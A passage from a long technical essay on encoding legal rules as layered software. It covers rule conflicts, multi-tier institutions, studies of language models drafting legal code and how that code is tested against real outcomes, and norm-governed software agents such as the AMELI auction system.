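S2 = {C, B}    only A defeats B, and C defeats A
S3 = {C, B}    no further change
```

The exemption and the ordinance both apply, so the office must share the records. The exemption only removes the obstacle to the duty in the ordinance and creates no duty of its own. Logicians call this reinstatement. The privacy law is overridden only for fraud inquiries and still applies to everyone else who asks, such as a landlord or a marketing company.

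If the legislature repeals the exemption, A and B remain. Nothing now defeats the privacy law, so the method accepts A and rejects B, and sharing is forbidden again. The ordinance has the same wording as before, and nobody has edited its encoding. The result for a fraud inquiry depends on which norms are in force:

| Norms in force | Result for a fraud inquiry |
|---|---|
| A | The office must not share the records |
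| A and B | The office must not share the records |
| A and C | The office may share the records |
| A, B and C | The office must share the records |

In a monolithic encoding, a developer might have written "if fraud inquiry, share records" when the exemption passed. After the repeal, someone would have to find that line and work out why it was there. In the layered version, the office enters an end date for the exemption. If the repeal takes effect on 1 July, a caseworker who later reviews a request from 20 June still gets the answer that applied on that date.

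People must still decide some questions. The method doesn't determine whether the fraud unit may keep records it received before July, which depends on the repealing statute or a court. It also doesn't determine whether the request is a "fraud inquiry". If the unit asks for the records of every tenant in the city to search for anomalies, the tenants could argue that this is surveillance rather than an inquiry, and someone has to decide which it is before the method can be applied.

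Finally, two norms of equal rank, scope and date can defeat each other, in which case the method accepts neither. The program should then send the request to an official, because waiting would have the same effect as enforcing the prohibition.

### Institutions that govern other institutions

In the income records case, the higher-ranking law displaces the ordinance. Higher institutions can also leave a lower rule in place and treat it as a violation. King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, built a system that checks for such violations. Each tier's rules govern the duties that the tier below imposes.

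Their example is a contract for photographs of storm damage. A company wants someone to report her location on request and to photograph damage nearby. The contract is the first tier. She has her own policy about which contracts she will accept, and this is the second tier. King and colleagues write obl(a, d) for a duty to do a before d happens, and pro(a, d) for a prohibition on a until d happens. In shortened form, the contract and the policy contain these norms:

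```
Contract:  obl(give_location, leave_area)
Policy:    pro(obl(give_location, leave_area), leave_area)
```

The contract requires her to reveal her location before leaving the area. In sensitive places, the policy prohibits the contract from imposing that duty until she leaves. It also prohibits the contract from requiring her to take a photograph until she accepts a request for one.

The researchers then ran a short sequence of events in which the company requests a photograph, she moves to a sensitive street, and the company asks where she is. The program found two violations by the contract. Before she had accepted, the contract obliged her to take the photograph, and it later obliged her to reveal a sensitive location. A second program searched for the smallest changes to the contract that would remove the violations. The changes it found would create the photograph duty only after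 she accepts, and the location duty only if the place is not sensitive.

The company can still write a bad contract under the policy. It can then revise the contract, achieve the same aim another way, or leave it unchanged and accept that she will refuse to sign. King and colleagues see this freedom as the main benefit of governing in tiers, because it leaves local decisions to the people at that level.

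The rent office could use the same structure before it adopts its recovery policy. It would encode the debt-counselling regulation as a second-tier norm that prohibits the office from imposing a duty to repay on anyone in counselling. A test case would then reveal the conflict with "recover every overpayment" before any tenant received a letter.

The storm-damage example is deliberately simple, and it assumes that a trusted third party can confirm that a place is sensitive without revealing it. The framework also detects a violation only when some sequence of events triggers the offending rule. King and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some violations, because a country's legislation as a whole can breach an EU directive before anyone has applied that legislation.

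*Automated multi-level governance compliance checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) examines real laws. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive requiring member states to make communications providers store data about people's calls and messages for 6 to 24 months. The United Kingdom implemented it in 2009. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive for violating the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

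The Charter refers to fairness and privacy, while the directive refers to stored data, which makes the two difficult for a computer to compare. The researchers connected them with counts-as rules. Storing data about someone's communications counts as storing personal data. Storing personal data without consent counts as non-consensual processing, and a duty to process data without consent counts as unfair processing, which the Charter prohibits. The program can therefore translate a concrete duty into abstract terms and compare it with the higher norm.

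The researchers tested the three laws on an invented series of events involving an internet provider, a suspect and a police officer. The British regulations, which they modelled as requiring storage for between 12 and 13 months, complied with the directive. The directive violated four of the Charter's prohibitions, including those on disrespecting privacy and on unfair processing. Once the suspect consented to storage, the directive no longer violated the prohibition on unfair processing but still violated the others.

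The case shows why checking a rule only against the level directly above is not enough, since a country can faithfully implement an unlawful directive. It is weaker evidence that a program could have predicted the judgment, because the article appeared three years after the ruling and its counts-as rules contain the interpretations that lawyers had disputed. Someone who thought compulsory storage was fair would have written a different rule and obtained a different result. The program makes the disputed step visible and applies it consistently, but a court still has to decide whether that step is right.

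### The Responsible Internet

The internet is a useful test of plural control because nobody owns all of it. Data usually crosses several networks, and each network's operator chooses where to send it next. Operators exchange information about available routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) and write policies that determine which routes they offer, accept and prefer. Users normally can't see or influence these choices, even though a route can expose their data to leaks or take it through a country whose laws they want to avoid.

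In 2020, Cristian Hesselman and colleagues proposed a "Responsible Internet" that would give users more control. Its inspection plane lets users ask how operators handle their data, and its control plane lets them specify how operators should handle it, generally by choosing paths. Its policy framework lets governing bodies set rules for the operators.

In *Accounting Value Effects for Responsible Networking*, Sileno and Grosso (2021) asked whether this would make the network responsible. Grosso had also worked on the proposal they criticize. They use three conditions for responsibility, taken from earlier work by Sileno, Boer and colleagues. A responsible agent can influence an outcome (control), anticipate the effects of acting or not acting (foreseeability), and judge those effects against a set of preferences or values (evaluation). These conditions concern how an agent acts, not who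 is liable for damage.

Their first criticism, which Sileno's slides call the responsibility gap, is that the proposal provides only control. A user could give one route a higher number than another, but the system would have no record of why. If she chose the route because it used less energy and the operator then switched to a dirtier power source, her number would stay the same. The system could not predict or evaluate the effect.

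The second criticism in the slides, regulative contingency, is that the proposal fixes the relationships between users, operators and governing bodies in advance, even though the right balance differs between places. Anonymity, for example, protects users and also makes it harder to hold them to account. Sileno and Grosso want the powers themselves to be programmable, so that a community can change who controls what without rebuilding the infrastructure.

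They sketch a path from a user's general aims to the policies that routers execute:

1. The user writes a high-level policy, such as "avoid operators that leak data". She can import policies from organisations she trusts and override any part of them.
2. She chooses sources of expectations, such as statistics on past leaks.
3. The system gathers the imported material and resolves the priorities. If two directives still conflict, it asks her for a more specific one.
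4. It combines the policy with the expectations to estimate the effects of using each operator, and produces a policy for present conditions.
5. It translates the result into a low-level language such as BGP policy.

Suppose three operators had 0, 2 and 9 leaks last year. The user's policy bars any operator with more than five and otherwise prefers the one with the fewest. The system bars the third operator and ranks the first above the second. If the second operator's count later rises to six, the system bars it too without the user changing anything, whereas a list of preferred routes without reasons would be out of date.

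The new policy may not take full effect at once. A change to the routes a network accepts takes effect promptly, but a change to the routes it advertises has to spread as other operators update their tables. Similarly, after an office amends a rule, some caseworkers apply the new version before others have heard of it.

The scheme is demanding for users, and since few people have a view on routing, most would keep the defaults. Sileno and Grosso would let operators and governing bodies supply default policies and expectations, and argue that this respects users because they can opt out at any time. But in practice, whoever writes a default that almost nobody changes holds most of the power. Operators would also hold the records of their own routing decisions, and might have a motive to falsify those records. Sileno and Grosso suggest requiring operators to share some of this data with an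 independent certifier. The scheme is a design sketch, and they report no working version.

### Normware and ordinary software

Sileno accepts that normware runs on software, just as software runs on physical devices, but he argues that people examine each level to answer different questions. A programmer looking for a mistake in the payment formula doesn't measure voltages. Similarly, someone can read every instruction in a program without learning who is entitled to change it, under what circumstances and for what purpose. He adds that software engineers usually describe systems by the order of instructions and the structure and flow of data, and pay less attention to what controls what.

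That is a good reason to draw a diagram of powers before writing code, but a weaker reason to recognise a new level of computing, because engineers already manage user permissions, configuration files and approval steps. A careful team could build the layered rent allowance without using the word "normware". The concept is useful if it leads them to notice, for example, that only a developer can stop a deduction.

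### What the layers cost

Adding layers of rules and powers makes simple systems worse. Sileno concedes that spelling out the power relationships adds impractical overhead when one component merely controls another. The payment formula needs dated values and an owner, but it doesn't need a voting procedure for its subtraction.

Checking several tiers also requires a lot of computation. In the worst-case estimate by King and colleagues, one component of the program's size is proportional to 2^(a+d), where a is the depth of nesting in what the norm requires and d is the depth in its deadline. An ordinary duty has a = 1 and d = 1, which gives a factor of 4. A norm about a duty has a = 2, which gives 8, and a norm about a norm about a duty gives 16. Each extra tier doubles this component even if the number of norms stays the same. Unknown events add more computation. If any of ten events could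 have happened at each of five unrecorded steps, the program must consider 10^5, or 100,000, possible histories.

New conflicts can arise between layers that are each correct. Suppose a court rules that the 14 days are working days and the legal officer updates the interpretation. If the model that flags late reports still uses calendar days, caseworkers will receive warnings about tenants who are on time. One developer might have changed both in a monolithic program, but in the layered office the record of interpretive choices has to link to both the code and the model, and someone has to check those links after every change.

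These drawbacks are easier to justify where several institutions share authority over a decision. For the rent allowance, that applies to recovery, waiver and data sharing rather than the monthly calculation.

### Who holds the last power

Any method for resolving conflicts can itself be disputed. Sileno traces the chain of authority behind contracts: contract law determines which contracts are valid, a legislature made contract law, voters elected the legislature, and an earlier legislature set the voting rules. Philosophers of law disagree about where such a chain ends. In a computer, it ends with whoever controls the primary drivers.

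In the rent office, a system administrator might hold the last power. The powers layer may allow only the head of the office to authorise waivers, but an administrator who can edit that layer can add her own name. Layering doesn't remove this power, but it can make it smaller and easier to watch. For instance, the office could require two people to approve a change to the core and send a copy of the log to an auditor whom neither of them controls. Appeals and overruling add a check from outside the software if the office has to obey the result.

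This still improves on a monolithic encoding, in which a developer exercises the last power with every routine update. But it works only if the administrators can't quietly bypass the layers. If they can change the database directly, an elaborate set of powers would mislead tenants about who is in charge.

### Evidence from working systems

Sileno concedes that the lack of a generally accepted norm language is even more marked in deployment. The Dutch data-exchange platform that runs on eFLINT shows that people can use a norm language in a real service, but not that an office benefits from separating interpretations, priorities and powers to amend the rules.

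Simpler policy languages have a longer track record. Sileno describes both BGP policies and XACML, the access-control language, as widely used. Their success is good evidence that organisations benefit from keeping policies separate from the systems that execute them. But these languages contain few or no explicit normative concepts, so their use doesn't test the more ambitious part of the proposal.

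*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers indirect evidence from OpenClaw, an ecosystem in which people run autonomous AI agents that find one another through open registries. Ruan drew up a list of 64 governance functions from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. He found public evidence for at most 19% of them (about 12), and no coordination between the institutions that should perform them. This suggests that governance layers don't appear just because agents interact. However, the scoring is one author's, against his own checklist, and it can't show that adding the missing layers would improve anything.

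A direct test would compare how two similar offices, one with a monolithic encoding and one with separate layers, apply the same change in the law. Researchers could measure how long each office takes, what the work costs and how many tenants receive a wrong decision in the meantime.

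## Translating, testing and updating the encoded norms

Once each layer has an owner, someone has to write its rules. Experts can write the code, or a language model can draft it for experts to review. An office can also use no code and have a language model apply the written norm directly to each case.

An expert would write the one-line formula for provision 1 of the rent allowance and test it. A language model could draft a similar line, which the office would run without the model once a reviewer had approved it. With direct application, the model would receive the text of the scheme and the tenant's file every time and return an amount.

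| | Experts write the code | A model drafts, experts review | A model applies the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect beforehand | The code and the reasons for each choice | The code, and the reasons if the reviewer records them | The text and the instructions to the model, but not how it will read them |
| Whether a decision repeats | The same facts give the same result | The approved program repeats its results, but a new draft may differ | The same file may get a different answer |
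| Where most of the work lies | Writing | Reviewing and testing | Checking individual decisions |

Horner and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and followed OpenAI's other advice on reproducible output, but the same input still produced different results. This variation does little harm when a model drafts code, because the office approves one draft and keeps it. If a model applies the norms directly to each case, however, two tenants with identical files could receive different amounts.

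A language model can explain its decisions fluently and still miss a condition. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean agency that gave facial images to 24 outside companies in June 2020 but did not disclose this on its website until October 2021. Korean law requires that people can look up such arrangements at any time. A language model concluded that the agency had complied because it had published the details, and overlooked the 16 months when people could not look them up.

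Direct application is safer when an official checks the result. A model could search tenants' letters for arguments the official should consider, such as a claim that a deposit was a repaid loan, and leave the decision to her.

### How good the drafts are

Generated code often runs without errors even when it encodes the wrong rule. Wiles asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four legal statements into input/output logic. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm. Two of these imposed a duty on the wrong people, and in one case the model's comments in the code stated the right result. GPT-4 is long out of date, and four statements are too few to estimate an error rate. But a compiler would not catch such mistakes in a newer model's code either.

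Horner and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on the complaint-handling rules of the Australian telecommunications code, which they split into 22 short passages. They compared the models' rules with 52 written by experts. OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules, of which 36 matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion. These matches covered 69% of the experts' rules and made up 63% of o3's. When GPT-4o received all the passages at once, it wrote only 36 rules. A higher share of them matched (29 of 36), but GPT-4o missed 23 of the experts' rules because it merged provisions that needed separate rules.

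In the experiments compared with the experts' rules, the models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly. They made more mistakes with conditions, including too many in some rules and too few in others. The experts' rules also had gaps. The telecommunications code requires a supplier to explain its priorities to a customer who asks for urgent treatment. Some models wrote a rule for this, but the experts had not, so the scoring counted a justified rule as a mistake. A reviewer who finds an unexpected rule in a draft should therefore reread the text.

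*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) used a more demanding standard, 95 decision models that the Dutch government runs on its environmental permit website. Some determine whether an activity needs a permit or a notification, and others check whether an application is complete. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the relevant articles of the Environment and Planning Act and had it generate each decision model five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,900 drafts. In two of the conditions, the prompt also listed the inputs and outputs that the decision model should have, such as "does the rotor diameter exceed 2m?"

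This list helped most. It raised structural similarity to the official version (measured from 0 to 1) from 0.32 to 0.43 for the permit decisions and from 0.36 to 0.55 for the completeness checks. Labels showing who does what in each sentence added almost nothing once the model had the list.

Similar structure did not guarantee the same decisions, however. Graus ran 58 of the decision models and their drafts on 13,080 combinations of inputs. On average, a draft agreed with its decision model on only 51 to 53% of the test cases. Agreement was about 60% for the completeness checks, but those have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would agree half the time. One draft about wind turbine noise had a structural score of 0.85 but gave the official answer in just 30% of cases. Another, for alarm installations, scored only 0.37 because GPT-5.1 had left out steps that only passed a value along,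 yet it gave the official answer in every case.

When Graus counted only the best of the five drafts, 19 of the 58 decision models matched completely. An office encoding a new law couldn't pick the best draft this way, because it has no finished version to compare the drafts with. But the test is harsh in one respect, because it weights strange combinations of inputs the same as common ones. Graus concludes that experts should specify the inputs and outputs, let the model draft the logic, and then check it. For provision 2 of the rent allowance, the coders' shared list of terms, with its three separate dates, could supply the inputs.

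Newer models can do much better on rules that consist mostly of numbers and dates. Bae had Gemini 3.8 Flash write functions that decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise. When the model was given exactly the provisions it needed, its functions agreed with Bae's hand-written rule in 98.9% of cases. When it was given no legal text, they still agreed in 93.9%, so the model had evidently learned much of the law during training.

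When a model lacks a relevant provision, someone has to supply it. When Claude Opus 5.5 received the main provisions without the transitional clause that protected some companies until 2018, its functions agreed with Bae's rule for only 58.5% of those companies. For 2015, a fuller selection of the law that included the clause raised the functions' agreement with the companies' own statements from 34.8% to 93.5%. The clause mattered less for Gemini, which often reached the same result through a different provision. In Bae's preplanned comparison, no way of selecting the law was better across all four models he tested.

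Kim and colleagues combine drafting with direct application. Their system turns each provision into code with three parts: when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions. A verifier scores the draft on five criteria, including logical completeness, and returns it for revision up to ten times by default. A language model then answers a checklist for each case about who acted, what they did, when and where. The question about time reveals the agency's 16-month delay.

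On cases under the EU's AI Act, its data protection regulation and Korean privacy law, this system beat the alternatives by 3.1 to 12.3 points on the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On US telemarketing and tax rules, where the alternatives included state-of-the-art reasoning models, it improved accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.4 points. Being able to inspect the code is therefore a better reason to use it than accuracy. A lawyer can read the rule once, though someone still has to check the answers about each case.

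### Boundary cases and properties

Tests matter whoever wrote the code, and the cheapest ones use values at which the result changes. For provision 1 they look like this:

| Income | Correct payment | A mistake that this test would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150.00 | A threshold set too low |
| 1,001 | 149.90 | Reducing the payment by a tenth of the whole income, which gives 49.90 |
| 2,500 | 0.00 | A reduction rate below 10% |
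| 2,501 | 0.00 | A missing lower limit, which gives −0.10 |

The last row is necessary because a program without the outer maximum passes the other three tests. The test at 1,001 euros would also show whether a programmer had decided to round down to whole euros.

Deadlines need the same kind of tests, and the expected answers should come from the record of interpretive choices. If the income changed on 1 March and the office counts calendar days from the day after, a report posted on 15 March is on time and one posted on 16 March is late. A third test should use a letter posted on 15 March that arrived on 18 March, since the legal officer decided that the posting date counts.

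A property is a statement that must hold for every input, so a computer can check it on thousands of invented cases without anyone working out the correct answers. For provision 1, the payment must always be between 0 and 150 euros and never rise when income rises, and one extra euro of income must never cost the tenant more than 10 cents. For US income tax, Bae required that tax never falls when wages rise and that long-term investment gains are never taxed more than the same amount in wages.

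Properties alone are a weak test, since a program that pays every tenant 100 euros satisfies all three properties of provision 1. They can also assume a disputed interpretation, as one of Bae's properties for the Korean rule did by relying on his own reading of the transitional clause. When a generated function violated that property, the model received the failing cases and rewrote the function to fit his reading. Among the cases where the decision changed, the companies' statements matched the new version in 215 and the old version in 170, so the property helped somewhat. But if a court preferred the other reading, the same procedure would have made correct code incorrect.

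### Comparing programs with each other

When two people have encoded a provision independently, the office can compare their programs on more than a few invented cases. For provision 1, a computer could compare them at every whole-euro income from 0 to 3,000 almost instantly. For rules with too many possible inputs to check them all, Bae cites research in which a solver searched for facts on which language models' versions of EU provisions gave different answers. If the same language model writes both programs, though, they are likely to share its misreadings, which a comparison can't detect.

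An established calculator can also supply expected answers. For US income tax, Bae used TAXSIM, a research calculator from the National Bureau of Economic Research, on 2,000 invented tax returns. Gemini's functions came within 1% of TAXSIM's result on almost every return, with or without the text of the law.

Some of the remaining differences came from errors in TAXSIM. The statute reduces a personal exemption in steps, whereas TAXSIM reduces it continuously, and the generated functions followed the statute more closely on the 52 returns affected. Bae also generated returns for 2023 but had to drop them because TAXSIM had no verified values for that year. For one taxpayer aged 66, it added the 2022 age supplement to the 2023 basic deduction, giving $15,600 instead of $15,700. When a program and a calculator disagree, someone therefore has to check the law before changing either.

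Merigoux and colleagues built Mlang, a compiler for the language in which the French tax administration writes its income tax rules. According to Bae, Mlang passed all 476 usable cases for 2018 from the administration's private tests, which lawyers had written, and later work extended the check to 2021. This is strong evidence that Mlang produces the same results as the administration, but the tests don't check whether the administration interprets the tax law correctly.

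For housing benefits, the French researchers found what they called micro-choices, small interpretive decisions made in turning the law into code. They found these through legal analysis and interviews rather than by comparing outputs. Comparing the program's outputs with those of a calculator built on the same choices would not reveal them.

### Comparing a program with real outcomes

The tests described so far took their expected answers from somebody's reading of the law or from another program. Bae's Korean study took them from 10,901 statements in which 1,677 listed companies declared, in their annual reports for 2015 to 2023, whether they were small or medium enterprises. This status brings tax, financing and procurement benefits. To determine it, a program needs a company's revenue, assets and industry, along with rules from a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and the addenda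 (closing provisions) of amending decrees.

Bae wrote a rule from these sources and added its less obvious parts one at a time. The basic version lets a company that outgrows the limits keep its status for a three-year grace period.

| Version of the rule | Agreement, all years | Agreement, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Size limits and grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% |
| With the 2014 transitional clause | 88.9% | 89–90% |
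| With the limit of one grace period per company | 89.1% | 89–90% |

The transitional clause made a visible difference in the years when it protected companies. The amounts in the main rules mattered little by comparison. Applying the higher 2025 limits to all earlier years changed 3.5% of the size decisions but raised agreement with the companies' statements only from 85.3% to 85.8%. A programmer who updated every amount but ignored the addenda would therefore have missed the provision with the larger effect.

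Bae also used the statements to choose between interpretations. Suppose a company's average revenue first exceeds the limit with its 2018 figures, which determine its status from April 2019. On one reading, the grace period begins at that point and the company keeps its status without a break, while on another it loses its status for a year and then regains it for three. Among companies outside the transitional clause, the two readings differed in 370 cases, and the statements matched the first in 280 of them.

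Testing a reading on the same records used to choose it would be circular, so Bae divided the companies in half, chose the reading on one half and tested it on the other. On the test half, the first reading agreed with 89.2% of the statements and the second with 86.8%. He repeated this with 1,000 random divisions and chose the same reading every time. The check rules out a fluke among particular companies, but not a mistake that most of them share.

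The quality of the records mattered even more for the transitional clause. Software had extracted the statements from the reports, and an audit found that it had misread about 2% of them. Before the corrections, the disputed cases split almost evenly, 113 to 104. After them, the statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of 189 disputed cases. A second person, who did not know Bae's answers, later agreed with him on 352 of the 353 reports that both could decide.

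The wording of the reports also supports his reading. Nine companies consistently claimed the status after the clause expired, which fits the other reading, but eight of them had copied the relevant sentence word for word from an earlier report and may have forgotten to update it. Companies that gave up the status were acting against their own financial interest, so they are more likely to have considered the decision.

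Bae examined a sample of the remaining disagreements, about 11% of all cases. Roughly a third seemed to involve companies that belonged to larger groups. The law excludes such companies, but his rule did not check for group membership. About another quarter were consistent with companies having used their grace period before the data began. These disagreements probably arose from missing facts rather than errors in encoding the law, so refining the code would not have helped.

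A rent office could test its program against old decisions in the same way, but agreement would not prove the program correct. If caseworkers have always counted repaid loans as income, a program that repeats the mistake will score well. Disagreements are more useful because each one identifies a file that someone can read. Decisions that tenants challenged and a court reviewed deserve more weight than routine ones.

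A single agreement figure can also be misleading. In a smaller comparison, Bae tested a program encoding a German rule that hospitals must perform a minimum number of operations a year to keep offering certain procedures. His best version agreed with 89.8% of 7,845 decisions by health insurers. Answering "entitled" every time would have agreed with 91.7% but missed every refusal, while his version found about 85% of them.

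Many of the errors involved hospitals that insurers had accepted even though they were below the minimum. Insurers may reject a hospital's forecast only if they have "justified substantial doubts", which a count of operations alone cannot establish. The share of hospitals below the minimum that kept their entitlement rose from 34% for 2021 to 71% for 2023. If waiver decisions for the rent allowance showed a similar pattern, the office could conclude that officials were exercising judgement and that it should not replace them with a cut-off.

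If a language model drafts the code, it must also have no access to the expected answers. Bae discarded his first round of drafts because 33 of 78 logs contained references to files from the evaluation. On questions that the model answered in both rounds without being given the law, it stated the correct revenue limit every time in the first round, but only 60% of the time after he isolated it. Access to the answers had made the first test overstate how well the model could answer without the law.

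### Changing the threshold

Suppose the legislature raises the threshold in provision 1 from 1,000 to 1,100 euros for applications made from 1 July. The office now needs both versions:

| Application made | Threshold | Payment at an income of 1,300 | Income at which the payment reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 June | 1,000 | 120 | 2,500 |
| From 1 July | 1,100 | 130 | 2,600 |

In August, two tenants with the same income can therefore receive different amounts, and both payments are correct. The program needs the date of each application, as well as the income and the month, to calculate the payment, so the office has to store that date. If the office has kept only the date of the first payment, it will need to search the old files for the application dates before the amendment takes effect.

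The old boundary tests remain valid for old applications. The new version needs its own tests at 1,100, 1,101 and 2,600 euros, and both versions need a pair of test applications dated 30 June and 1 July. The office can also run all its current cases through the two versions and compare the results. These should differ only for incomes between 1,000 and 2,600 euros, and never by more than 10 euros. Any other difference means that the developer has changed more than the threshold. The risk of this is greater if a language model rewrites the whole program after each amendment, so it is safer to have the model propose an edit to the approved code.

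The amendment also raises questions of interpretation. A tenant who applied in May might report a change in income in August. If her report counts as a new application, she moves to the higher threshold; otherwise she stays on the lower one. She might also withdraw her application and submit another to gain 10 euros a month. The legal officer should settle both points before July and add the decisions to the record of choices.

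Sometimes the law changes retroactively. If the legislature passed the amendment on 20 July but applied it from 1 July, a tenant who applied on 2 July and was paid 120 euros on 15 July would be owed another 10. The caseworker's payment was correct under the rules at the time. To show this later, the system needs to record when each version entered the program as well as which applications it covers.

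### Transitional provisions and obsolete law

A transitional provision determines how cases that began under an old rule move to a new one. The legislature could add, for example, that tenants who applied before 1 July move to the new threshold the following January. A tenant who applied in May with an income of 1,300 euros would then receive 120 euros in December and 130 in January. The program would have to check both her application date and the payment month.

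Lawyers distinguish between a rule that is in force and a rule that applies to a particular case. A repealed rule can still apply to events before its repeal, and a new rule can be in force before it applies to anyone. A program that selects the version in force today, or on the date of the decision, will therefore sometimes choose the wrong one.

In US income tax, for example, the tax authority publishes the amounts for each year in the previous autumn. When people file in April, the newest document covers the current year, but their returns cover the year before. In Bae's test of 11 tax years, choosing the latest document was wrong every time, while choosing by the tax year named in the text was always right. The mistake matters because using the previous year's amounts changed the tax by at least 1% on half of his test returns.

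In Korea, a company's status as a small or medium enterprise depends on the preceding year's figures and lasts for a year from April. When the government raised some of the limits in September 2025, none of the 44 companies between the old and new limits changed to that status in their reports for that year. A program that applied the new limits immediately would have reclassified them too early.

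Obsolete law is also a problem, because the official Korean text keeps the addenda of every past amendment at the end, including clauses that expired years ago. Bae first used a simple rule that kept addenda without a stated end date for up to five years. This rule found only about half of the relevant articles and included many irrelevant ones. A second tool, which read the start and end dates in each article, selected all the right ones. But he wrote the list of correct answers himself after building the tool, so the perfect score needs independent confirmation.

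Language models do not solve this problem by themselves. Bae cites a study in which nine models, given Chinese court cases from around the time the Civil Code was introduced, strongly favoured the newer law. In another study, on French tax law, an ordinary search system used to supply a model with provisions never retrieved the version that had applied at the time. An office that has a model apply the text directly must therefore select the right version first. A wrong choice would be hard to notice, because an answer based on last year's law can look just as convincing as a correct one.

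The old rent allowance threshold should stay in the system after the last tenant has moved to the new one, because the office may still have to reopen earlier months. The developer should close the old version to new applications and keep it, with its tests, until nobody can reopen a case that depends on it. If a rule on limitation periods sets that date, the system should include that rule too, with its own version history.

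## Applying norms among software agents

The office can test its own program before relying on it, but it can't test other people's. Suppose tenants start to report their income through software agents supplied by several companies. The office sees the reports, but not the agents' code or the tenants' instructions to them. If a report leaves out a second job, the agent could have a bug, or the tenant may have asked it to omit the job.

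Artikis, Sergot and Pitt's *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* deals with open systems of this kind, in which the members' inner workings are not public and nobody can predict what the members will do. The researchers therefore write norms only about what an outsider can observe. For tenants' agents, "Report the amount on the payslip" would be a better norm than "Be honest about your income", because honesty depends on what an agent knows, while an official can compare the report with the payslip.

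An agent in commerce usually represents someone, its principal. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) argue in *Regulated MAS* that the regulations then apply to the principal, just as a business owner is still responsible for a government filing her accountant prepared. Under the rent allowance, provision 2 still binds the tenant when her agent sends the report, so the office has to know which tenant each agent represents.

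### An electronic institution step by step

In an electronic institution, agents can communicate only through software that checks each message against the rules. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe a program that runs such institutions. Designers write the rules in ISLANDER, and AMELI loads them. The example is a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Its rules have five parts:

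- Roles determine what an agent may do. The market has trade managers, who supervise, and traders, who become buyers or sellers.
- Scenes are group conversations with a fixed protocol. Traders first gather in a meeting room and then trade in a trade room.
- Permitted messages depend on the state of the scene. The protocol is a diagram in which each arrow leads from one state to the next and carries a type of message or a time limit. An arrow can also have conditions, for example that buyers can accept only the lowest offer of the round.
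- Transitions connect the scenes. Some let an agent choose where to go next, and others make it wait until more agents arrive.
- Norms create obligations that can carry over into another scene. A buyer that accepts an offer has to pay.

AMELI itself consists of software agents with different jobs. A trade goes like this:

1. The institution manager admits a trader. From then on, the trader communicates only with its governor, a program that acts as its intermediary.
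2. The trader tells the trade manager what it wants to buy or sell. When enough traders want the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trade room.
3. A transition manager checks that the trader may enter the trade room as a buyer.
4. The buyer sends a bid to its governor, which forwards it to the manager of that scene. If the bid matches an arrow leaving the current state, the scene manager passes it on and updates the state. Otherwise the governor tells the buyer that the bid failed.
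5. If the buyer accepts an offer, its governor records an obligation to pay and deletes it once the buyer has sent the payment message.

Esteva and colleagues show a run in which a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the bid because it violated a condition in the protocol, so the sellers never received it.

AMELI can run a different market once someone loads new rules, and an agent needs only a communication channel to take part. Esteva and colleagues demonstrate this with a small auction and report no measurements with many agents or with hostile ones. AMELI also controls obligations less strictly than messages. Its listed operations add obligations and remove them after fulfilment, but none penalises a buyer that never pays.

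### Physical ability, power and permission

AMELI classifies each message as valid or invalid. Artikis and colleagues ask separately whether an agent is physically able to perform an act, whether it has the institutional power to give the act its effect, and whether it has permission. Further rules determine the sanctions.

Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, specifies norms for software agents that share a resource such as a storage device. A chair assigns "the floor", which is exclusive use of the device for a limited time. The chair has the power to assign the floor to an agent if nobody holds it and that agent is the best candidate, for instance because it asked first. The chair's permission is narrower than its power, because it must not choose an agent that has already had the floor three times in a row.

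| Act | Power | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with no pending request asks for the floor | Yes | Yes | The request counts |
| An agent asks again while its request is pending | No | Yes | The chair ignores the request, and there is no sanction |
| The chair picks the best candidate for the fourth time in a row | Yes | No | The agent gets the floor, and the chair incurs a sanction |
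| The chair assigns the floor while someone else holds it | No | No | Nothing changes, and the chair incurs a sanction |

In the third row, the chair has the power to make the assignment but not the permission, like the caseworker who had the power to recover 40 euros. If the programmer had merged power and permission into one rule, the fourth assignment would have no effect, and an agent that had done nothing wrong would lose the device because of the chair's mistake. With separate rules, the agent can rely on the assignment and the chair bears the consequences.

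Artikis used an automated reasoning program to check that every forbidden assignment leads to a sanction. That proof assumes the system detects every assignment.

### Agents that change their own rules

The agents can also vote to change some of the rules while the system is running. Artikis leaves three settings open: how to choose the best candidate (four options), how many consecutive turns an agent may have (three options), and whether the holder may use the device for any purpose or only the one named in its request (two options). Together these allow 24 sets of rules.

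One agent proposes a change to a setting, and another has to second it. If no agent objects, the change takes effect. Otherwise, the agents debate the proposal and then vote on it. They can hold another vote to change the required majority, but the highest-level rules are fixed, so someone outside the system has to choose them.

Agents could exploit some combinations. If the chair favours agents that name a particular purpose, but the holder may use the device for anything, an agent can name the favoured purpose to jump the queue and then use the device for something else. Artikis therefore gives no agent the power to propose this combination, which rules out three of the 24 sets. This works only if the designer notices the loophole beforehand.

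### Preventing violations or responding to them

An institution can make a violation impossible, which is called regimentation, or leave it possible and respond to it, which is called enforcement. An auction house can regiment forbidden bids by blocking their transmission, or by redefining a valid bid so that forbidden bids have no effect even if agents send them. To enforce the norm instead, it can accept the bid and punish the bidder, for example by excluding it from other auctions.

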